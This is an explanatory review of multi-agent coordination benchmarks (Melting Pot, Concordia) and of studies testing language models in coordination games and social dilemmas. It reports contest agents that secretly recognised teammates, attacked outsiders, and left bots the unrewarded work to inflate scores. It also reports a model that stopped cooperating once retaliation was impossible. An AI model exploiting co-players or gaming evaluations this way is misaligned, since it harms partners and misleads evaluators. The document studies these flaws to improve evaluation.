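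In the 2023 contest, entrants found such strategies. Trivedi and colleagues report that the contest attracted over 600 participants in more than 100 teams. Each entrant had to supply a focal population for each of four games: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma and Territory: Rooms. In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn points from the walls they claim. They can also break into other rooms and remove the occupants for the rest of the game.

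In the first phase, 73 teams tested agents on 22 public scenarios. For the next ten days, 23 teams could see their scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios and adjust their agents. Each team then chose up to three of its existing submissions for the final, which ran each on all 51 scenarios and counted the team's best. A score of 1 matched the developers' best baseline agent, and 8 of the 23 teams scored higher.

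The winning entry was a set of hand-written programs, one for each game, with no learned behavior. Its designers watched how each program did in various scenarios and refined its rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, the program collected "defect" tokens whenever any were in view and then interacted with the nearest player, even one from its own population. In Clean Up, the focal agents lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water became cleaners and the others at the wall only ate.

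The program for Territory: Rooms first had the agent make a fixed sequence of turns and shots with the beam that claims walls. If a neighbour didn't perform the same sequence, the agent treated it as an outsider. The agent later tried to zap any outsider it could reach, preferably just after the outsider had fired and could not yet fire back.

This opening sequence is the kind of private convention that zero-shot coordination is meant to rule out. The team monkey_king, also in the top six, used hand-written rules too, but its agents began Territory: Rooms by painting their own walls without the beam. If the two teams' agents had met, the winner's agents would have identified monkey_king's as outsiders and eventually attacked them. In Clean Up, both teams' agents lined up to count their own members and assign jobs, but in different places and at different times.

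### What happened to the bots

Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the bots with poor returns, and that the problem was worst among hand-coded entries. In one example from videos of the agents, two focal agents removed the only outsider and then shared the territory, much as in the land calculation.

A milder case came from Clean Up, in a scenario where bots start cleaning once a focal player does. The focal agents lined up to recognise one another, cleaned long enough to get the bots started, and then ate apples while the bots cleaned. Trivedi and colleagues note that this need not lead to an antisocial outcome. Apples still grow, but the bots are left with the work that earns no reward.

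However, a poor return for the bots doesn't always mean that the focal agents behaved badly. In the practice scenarios for Territory: Rooms with a single outsider, the outsider was either an aggressor or a bot that did nothing. Removing an aggressor could be self-defence, but it would be needless to remove a bot that did nothing. For the open-map version of Territory, Leibo and colleagues had recommended zapping an overactive visitor early so that it couldn't disrupt the others. Background returns are therefore easier to interpret when researchers report them separately for each kind of bot and compare them with what the same bots earn alongside other focal populations.

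The second score also depends on which scenarios it includes. When Leibo and colleagues measured background returns in 2021, they left out resident scenarios because these contain too few bots for a good sample. The attack on the lone outsider took place in a resident scenario, so their measure would have missed it.

### What the organisers concluded

The organisers had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and they had not anticipated hand-coded entries. But training does not prevent such exploitation if the designer rewards it. One of the top six teams gave its Territory: Rooms agents a training bonus of 1 for removing another player and 0.75 for claiming a wall.

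Trivedi and colleagues also concluded that they should have ranked entries by their scores in each game, because the top two teams excelled in a few games but did very badly in others. They suspected that the final scenarios were more like the practice ones than they had intended, and recommended more varied scenarios in future.

They also proposed using several measures of social welfare and checking what happens to the background players. The contest paper mentions two alternatives to the total return of all players: Nash welfare, based on the product of the returns, and Rawlsian welfare, the return of the worst-off player. In the land example, the attack lowers all three measures. But suppose the focal players used the captured land so well that they earned 165 each. The product and the lowest return would still fall to zero, but the total would rise from 300 to 330, so a contest that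 added only the total as a measure would reward this attack.

### Cooking: agents that never learned the task

Counting the bots' returns would not fix the second problem, because an agent may be harmless and still be a useless partner. In an extreme case from 2021, Leibo and colleagues tested six kinds of trained agent in two Collaborative Cooking kitchens. All of them earned 0.0, no more than random play, even with the partners they had trained with.

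The test scores don't show this failure. The table gives returns in the kitchen where a counter separates the players and neither can make soup alone. A3C and V-MPO are two standard learning algorithms, and the exploiter is an agent trained directly on each test scenario.

| Agent | With training partners | First scenario with bots | Second scenario with bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 0.0 | 211.7 | 0.2 |
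| V-MPO | 0.0 | 125.0 | 0.0 |
| Random play | 0.0 | 198.6 | 0.0 |
| Exploiter | – | 268.9 | 34.0 |

Every cook receives the reward for a delivered soup, so a focal agent earns points when the bots do the cooking. Random play earned 198.6 this way in the first scenario. V-MPO earned much less, probably because its agents got in the bots' way.

Melting Pot's rescaling makes the result look better still. In the first scenario, the lowest return was V-MPO's 125.0 and the highest was the exploiter's 268.9, so A3C's return of 211.7 gives it a score of (211.7 − 125.0)/(268.9 − 125.0), or 0.60. Random play scores 0.51. In one scenario from the other kitchen, where players can reach every area, A3C scores 0.82 and random play 0.81. Someone who saw only A3C's scores might conclude that it was a fairly good partner, although it had earned nothing when no bots were there to cook.

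Melting Pot 2.0 has seven kitchens, and Agapiou and colleagues again found scores very close to random. They attribute this partly to training without the extra rewards that most other researchers use to guide agents towards a finished soup. They left these rewards out so that they could train agents the same way in every game, but without the rewards, two agents that are just starting to learn rarely complete the full recipe together by chance.

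One type of scenario helps to separate cooking skill from teamwork because the partner never moves. In a two-player kitchen, the focal agent then has to do every step itself and has nobody to coordinate with. In three of these kitchens, even exploiters trained on the scenario did no better than random play, which a failure to understand a partner can't explain.

Later work shows that other methods can make progress on the learning problem. In 2024, *CoDreamer* tested agents that learn a model of the game and exchange learned messages. It used four Melting Pot games, two of them set in kitchens. The comparison algorithm never scored above 0.1 on a normalised scale, while CoDreamer came close to 1 in a quarter of its runs. But these figures pool all four games, so the best runs could all come from one of them. The agents also played only with their training partners, and a stranger would not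 know what their messages mean.

Once agents can cook, their difficulty with unfamiliar partners becomes visible. Villin and colleagues' best method, for example, earned less on average with newly trained partners than with the partners it had trained with, though it did not earn less with Melting Pot's own bots.

### Pure coordination: agents that learned one convention

In Pure Coordination in the Matrix, players earn points by matching on one of three equally valuable colours, so which colour they settle on is a matter of convention. In 2021 the game had eight players. These are A3C's returns, with an exploiter's for comparison. Random play earned about 0.1 to 0.2.

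| Players in the game | A3C | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Training partners only | 4.4 | – |
| Seven focal players, one bot | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Four focal players, four bots with mixed preferences | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| One focal player, seven bots that prefer colour A | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| One focal player, seven bots that prefer colour B | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| One focal player, seven bots that prefer colour C | 1.6 | 3.2 |

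Unlike the cooks, these agents had clearly learned the game. Their returns fell when they had to join a group with its own convention, even though a visitor could do much better, as the exploiter did. The other five kinds of agent had the same trouble, earning between 0.4 and 1.8 with the three groups of committed bots.

A3C's high return in the scenario with four bots is not evidence of teamwork with strangers either. Leibo and colleagues designed that scenario so that focal agents could do well by watching what others collected and interacting mainly with familiar players.

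Reciprocity helps little with this problem. An agent that has learned to punish defectors has nobody to punish here, because every player wants to match. Tit for tat would work with bots that never change colour, but two players that copy each other's last choice can keep swapping, as in the repeated lever game.

A related game, Rationalizable Coordination, gives the three colours different values, which two strangers can both use as a clue, much like the odd lever in Hu and colleagues' example. A3C earned 12.6 with its training partners. As a lone visitor, it earned 6.0 with bots that preferred the most valuable colour, 1.3 with those that preferred the middle one and 3.1 with those that preferred the least valuable. The exploiter earned 8.7, 6.4 and 7.7 with the same three groups of bots.

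In a zero-shot coordination test, two well-prepared strangers should both choose the most valuable colour. An agent that always chose that colour would score poorly in Melting Pot when paired with bots committed to either of the other colours, because it would not join their inferior convention. These visitor scenarios are therefore closer to ad hoc teamwork than to zero-shot coordination.

Version 2.0 has two-player and eight-player versions of each game, and adds bots that copy the focal player's previous choice or change colour partway through. Agapiou and colleagues do not list Pure Coordination among the groups of games where agents failed to generalise at all. They report that in most games outside those groups, scores were above random but left a lot of room for improvement.

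The choice of bots can also make a rigid agent look moderately capable. In five of the six scenarios in the two-player version of Pure Coordination, the agent plays with a different kind of partner: a bot that always prefers A, one that always prefers B, one that always prefers C, one drawn at random from these three types, and one that copies the agent. An agent that always picks A would match almost every time with the A bot and the copier, never with the B or C bots, and a third of the time with the random draw. It would average about 47 percent of the maximum across these five scenarios without adapting to its partners.

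### What an average over games can hide

A high total in the 2023 Melting Pot contest doesn't show that an agent is reasonably good at coordination games, because none of the contest's four games was a cooking or pure coordination game. The full suite does include coordination games, but whether a high total means an agent is reasonably good at them depends on how high the total is and how much weight those games have.

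Melting Pot 2.0's main tests of coordination are eleven games: seven cooking games, two versions of Pure Coordination and two of Rationalizable Coordination. Suppose the suite has exactly 50 equally weighted games, each scored from 0 to 1. An agent that scores 0 in those eleven games and 0.8 in the other 39 averages 0.62, so it would rank above an agent that scores 0.6 in every game.

An agent could score zero in all eleven games and still reach a total of 0.78 with perfect scores in the other 39. If its only zeros were in the two Pure Coordination games, it could reach 0.96. The contest's scores gave even less assurance, because they could exceed 1. An entry that scored 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 in the four games would average 1.125 and beat one that scored 1.05 in each, although the second entry did better in three of them.

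The winning program came first on the overall average despite a weakness in the prisoner's dilemma, which appeared in both its individual game scores and its capability profile. That weakness is unsurprising, since the program preferred to defect even on its own population. *Beyond the high score* raises the possibility that at least one leading team had tuned its agents for scenarios where cooperation brought little benefit.

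Trivedi and colleagues checked the ranking using the interquartile mean, which averages scores after dropping the best and worst quarters of the episodes. The teams stayed in the same order, though their scores were closer together. This check limits the effect of a few extreme episodes, but it doesn't reveal whether a team did badly in a whole game. If episodes from all four games are pooled, the interquartile mean could discard most of a team's results from its worst game.

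Separate scores for each game would reveal such weaknesses, especially if researchers also reported returns with training partners and returns for random play. In cooking, the agents' zero return with training partners shows that they had not learned the task, and the high return for random play shows that the bots were earning the points. In Pure Coordination, high returns with training partners and low returns with committed bots point to a problem with unfamiliar conventions. Splitting the scenarios by the number of bots would also reveal differences that an average hides. A3C's rescaled score averages 0.66 over the five Pure Coordination scenarios, but it is about 0.9 when at least half the players are focal and 0.5 when A3C is the only focal player.

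Better reporting still can't show whether separately designed populations are compatible, because the standard test never puts them in the same game. A contest could test this by using one entry as the background population for another. The 23 finalists of 2023 would have made 253 pairs.

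## Language-model agents tested in both kinds of game

Researchers can pair separately designed agents more easily when the agents are language models. These models usually haven't been trained on the game they play. They read the rules and the current position as text and write their next move, so the same model can play a kitchen game, a maze game and a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers can then check whether a model that does well in common-payoff games also does well in mixed-motive ones.

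Language models also bring human habits to a game. Hu and colleagues designed zero-shot coordination so that agents could not rely on shared names, but a model that reads about a cat, a dog and a light can use those names to coordinate. If the game allows talk, two models can also agree on a convention instead of guessing one. Outsiders rarely know what a model read in training, so they may not be able to tell whether it is generalizing or repeating what it read about a well-known game such as the prisoner's dilemma.

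### GPT-4 in four Melting Pot games

*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent built on GPT-4 in 30 Melting Pot scenarios from four games: a divided kitchen, a prisoner's dilemma, and two- and eight-player versions of rock-paper-scissors. The prompts explained the rules but not how the bots would behave. GPT-4 chose the goals, and ordinary code worked out the steps to reach them.

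The agent handles strangers much as type-based methods do in ad hoc teamwork, except that it writes its own list of types. GPT-4 describes a co-player's possible strategies in words, such as "always defect", and uses each description to predict what the co-player will do next. Each description has a value V, which changes after every prediction:

V ← V + 0.3 (r − V)

Here r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent treats a description as confirmed once V reaches 0.7. If V starts at 0, four correct predictions in a row raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. A single mistake then lowers it to 0.23, so the agent can quickly drop a description that has stopped working.

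In the kitchen, a common-payoff game, the GPT-4 agent earned more than every comparison agent in every scenario. One of those agents, a standard reinforcement-learning agent, did moderately well with a skilled partner but very badly with an unhelpful one, because in self-play it had learned to do only its own share of the work. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mixed-motive game, the GPT-4 agent came first in five of the ten scenarios, but a trained agent called OPRE earned the most overall. OPRE had done poorly in every kitchen scenario.

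Cross and colleagues report that GPT-4 often worked out the co-player's strategy but wasted time walking to distant tokens when others were closer, so poor judgement about when to cooperate may not explain the result. They also replaced GPT-4 with Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, keeping the surrounding code the same. Llama 3 did better than GPT-3.5 in the kitchen but worse in the prisoner's dilemma. Each result in the main comparison is an average over only five episodes, and all three models are now several generations old.

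### The 2024 Concordia contest

The Concordia contest applied Melting Pot's design to agents that talk. Its organisers describe five games in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, published in December 2025:

- Reality Show: contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt.
- Pub Coordination: friends try to meet at the same pub, but they have different favourites and a pub may be closed.
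- Haggling: merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- Labor Collective Action: workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning.
- State Formation: two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.

An agent states in ordinary language what it wants to do, and a "game master" program decides what happens. The 25 teams that entered final agents wrote code that controls what a language model reads and how the agent uses the model's answers. They did not train a model. Every entry ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so differences in score came from this code and from chance.

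As in Melting Pot, entries in the Concordia contest played both as residents and as visitors. The 14 held-out scenarios had unfamiliar settings and background characters. In the 2023 Melting Pot contest, agents could raise their scores at the bots' expense, but the Concordia organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains that others shared. They also included some uncooperative groups to see whether agents would adapt.

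The organisers rescaled scores so that 0 was the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 the highest. The average was 0.426, and only five entries did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Having to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points in each case.

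The tag for discouraging antisocial behaviour refers to enforcing norms, for example by pressuring a worker who keeps earning while others strike. Only Reality Show and Labor Collective Action had this tag, and both were also tagged for persuasion and calculation. The contest therefore didn't test how well agents enforce norms when they don't also have to persuade anyone.

In the final, the five best entries and the rational agent played one another. The entry that led the first phase came last of the six by Elo rating, which is based on wins and losses, and fourth by three other ranking methods. The entry that was fourth by Elo in the first phase won by every method. Its designers had told it to look for common ground between the other agents while still considering its own expected profit. Success with the organisers' characters therefore did not reliably predict success with other teams'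 agents, although the five finalists' first-phase ratings were so close (1562 to 1588) that chance may explain part of the change.

Two teams tried to make their agents recognise copies of themselves or potential colluders, much as the 2023 winner had. They finished 20th and 23rd of 26 by Elo, counting the baseline. Participants often found that an agent's actions didn't match what it had just said, which they attributed to the language model. Several also reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the held-out ones. The average of 0.426 therefore reflects a small model from 2024 and some overfitting, and doesn't measure what current models can do.

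### Two agents with half a map each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave 32 models a task with a shared goal in *The Collaboration Gap*. Two agents had to find a route through a six-by-six maze, but each saw a map with about half the squares hidden. They could exchange messages in any form and had to agree on every move. For comparison, each model also solved mazes alone, once with a full map and once with both half-maps.

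The agents score (a − b)/a, where a is the number of steps in the shortest route and b is the number of steps between the goal and where they stop. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75. Another language model, GPT-4.1, extracts the agreed route from the conversation.

About half the models solved nearly every maze alone with the full map. Almost all did worse when working with a copy of themselves. GPT-5 did only slightly worse, with pairs scoring 0.99. GPT-4.1 mini could solve mazes alone, but its pairs averaged 0.39 and reached the goal in only 1 percent of attempts.

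Many failures came from mismatched conventions. In one conversation, two copies of Grok 3 used coordinates such as (1, 2), but one put the row first and the other put the column first. The error wasn't obvious because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), look the same either way. Stronger models tended to prevent such mistakes by explaining their coordinates in the first message. When o3 wrote only the opening message and a weaker model took over, the weaker pair did substantially better.

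The table shows four models from different developers. The model in the left-hand column sent the first message.

| First model | With Grok 3 mini | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With Claude Sonnet 4 | With GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

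Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest score when paired with its own copy, 0.48, but averaged about 0.73 with the other three models. Agents usually score higher in self-play than in cross-play. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes kept confirming the previous move without proposing another. At other times they split up to explore, which the grading program couldn't track, so their score is probably too low.

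Davidson and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of whether language models have acquired ad hoc teamwork without specific training. The prompt may have widened the gap by telling agents that the game was timed and that they should hurry, which could discourage them from explaining their coordinates. The solo prompt contained the same instruction, but an agent working alone doesn't need to explain its coordinates to anyone.

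Copies do better than mixed pairs in some other tasks. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tested seven models in a game where one agent writes a clue and another tries to identify the intended word. Pairs of different models did consistently worse than pairs of copies. However, in at least one of these comparisons the score for copies was 100 percent by construction, so mixed pairs could not have scored higher.

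### Conventions that seem natural

The maze agents can talk until they agree. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models in nine small common-payoff games, most of which leave no room for such discussion. The prompts explained cross-play and told the models to aim for a high cross-play score.

One game is a version of the cat-and-dog signalling game that Forkel and colleagues used. In this version, Alice can signal the pet with a light for free, or remove a wall so that Bob sees it, which takes 5 points off the 10 for a correct guess. A wrong guess loses 10 points. If Bob always guesses, the light gives a higher expected score than removing the wall only when he has more than a 75 percent chance of reading it correctly, since 10 × 0.75 − 10 × 0.25 = 5.

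Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for the cat and did well when paired with a copy of itself. In a game with GPT-5.2 as Bob, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better, then chose "on" for the cat. GPT-5.2 described using "on" for the dog as the natural convention, and the pair lost 10 points. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall, although they are weaker than the frontier models at mathematics and coding.

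Wording that had no effect on payoffs changed what the models did. When the researchers replaced "on" and "off" with "red" and "blue", GPT models removed the wall more often and Qwen3-14B did so less often. Some models relied on alphabetical order, which would give different answers in different languages. For example, "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German.

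Names can also conflict with payoffs. In one lever game, one lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and another is marked with a big red arrow. When researchers asked models to write programs to play it, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Either rule would work if everyone followed it. Names helped in other games. In a hint game where success depended on relating words to actions, models that chose each move directly, instead of writing a program, matched human scores.

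Newer models are not consistently better. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2. A short principle in the prompt helped more reliably. When instructed to avoid any convention that they could swap for an equivalent one, models consistently removed the wall. This principle serves the same purpose as the shared learning rule in zero-shot coordination. It reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, but it also made agents too cautious in games where they could have formed a convention during play.

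### Whether models that coordinate well also cooperate

Two studies each tested the same models in both coordination games and social dilemmas. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew the number of rounds in advance. Coordination rates ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85. In social dilemmas such as prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Models that coordinated at similar rates could therefore differ widely in how often they cooperated.

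Models with fairly similar cooperation rates could also behave very differently:

| Model | Overall cooperation | After the co-player cooperated | After the co-player defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases through round nine and never in round ten, when the co-player could no longer retaliate. Across generations of small OpenAI models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. In Google's Flash series, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3.

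The study's design weakens these comparisons in two ways. First, its coordination category includes matching pennies, which is zero-sum, and two versions of Bach or Stravinsky, so the narrow range is not a clean measure of skill in common-payoff games. Second, the models faced different co-players. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played both one another and fixed strategies. Nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies, with one trial per combination. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more often with generous co-players, so the overall rates partly reflect which co-players each model faced. The rates after a co-player cooperated are less affected by this problem, and they still differ widely.

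In August 2026, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues tested 13 models in one-shot games without communication (*Do LLMs Beat Nash?*). They told each model that its counterpart was the same model and that it should maximise its own reward. They scored the joint payoff on a scale where 0 is the payoff at the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium (neither player could gain by changing strategy alone) and 1 is the highest possible joint payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, mutual defection gives a joint payoff of 2, which scores 0, and mutual cooperation gives 6, which scores 1. Two players who each cooperate half the time average 4.5, which scores (4.5 − 2)/(6 − 2), or about 0.63.

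Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1.00 in five of seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna coordinated better than it cooperated. It scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in coordination, stag hunt, chicken and anti-coordination (where players gain by choosing different actions), but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, public goods and Bach or Stravinsky.

Some smaller models had a different weakness. Gemma 3 12B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in stag hunt and public goods but below −0.5 in anti-coordination, because its copies tended to make the same choice. A model that matches its partner well can therefore still struggle to take a different role, and common-payoff games may require either skill. The 11 smaller models did much worse in games with teams of two or three, especially with three actions to choose from. The researchers left Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna out of the team games because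 of cost.

Comparing two separate studies also suggests that a model that tends to cooperate can still choose a convention incompatible with its partner's. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the most cooperative models in Affonso's social dilemmas, but in Hayler and colleagues' lever game it always followed the arrow, which fails with a partner that follows the payoffs. The comparison is loose because the model chose moves directly in the first study and wrote programs in the second.

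### Copies, prompts and familiar games

Testing a model with its own copy can make a prisoner's dilemma work like a common-payoff game. If the two copies always choose the same action, they can only get 3 points each or 1 point each, so cooperating is better for both and neither can exploit the other. High scores in Sinishaw and colleagues' social dilemmas are therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat a stranger.

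*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) raises a related problem, using a game in which players contribute to a common fund and risk a loss if the group gives too little. In a group of copies, a model that responds to the risk may produce the same pattern as one that follows a fixed rule. In the paper's October 2026 experiment, several models contributed the same amount at every level of risk, even though they ranked the choices correctly when asked separately. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most of them gave less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving its fair share at high risk.

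*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar gap between prediction and action in GPT-4. In a repeated game like Bach or Stravinsky, GPT-4 could predict that its co-player would alternate between the two options, but it didn't act on the prediction. Asking it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own significantly improved coordination. A low score can therefore come from a prompt that doesn't elicit an ability the model already has.

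Prompts can also make a model look worse at coordinating with itself. In the cat and dog game, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 percent of cases. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy, the figure fell to about 5 percent. Instead, it turned the light on for either pet, so Bob could not tell which pet it was. Affonso had planned to vary the cover story and the stated goal but did not do so at scale, so it is unclear how far the differences between models would persist with different wording.

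Familiarity with the games is harder to rule out. Affonso varied the labels or their order, as did Sinishaw and colleagues, so that a preference for one label wouldn't look like a strategy. But a model can still recognise a prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs and repeat the textbook answer. Randomly generated mazes mostly avoid this problem because a model can't have memorised the route, but they test only players who share a goal. Concordia's organisers changed the time, place and number of players in their mixed-motive games, but a strike or a haggle over fruit still resembles many stories in a language model's training data.
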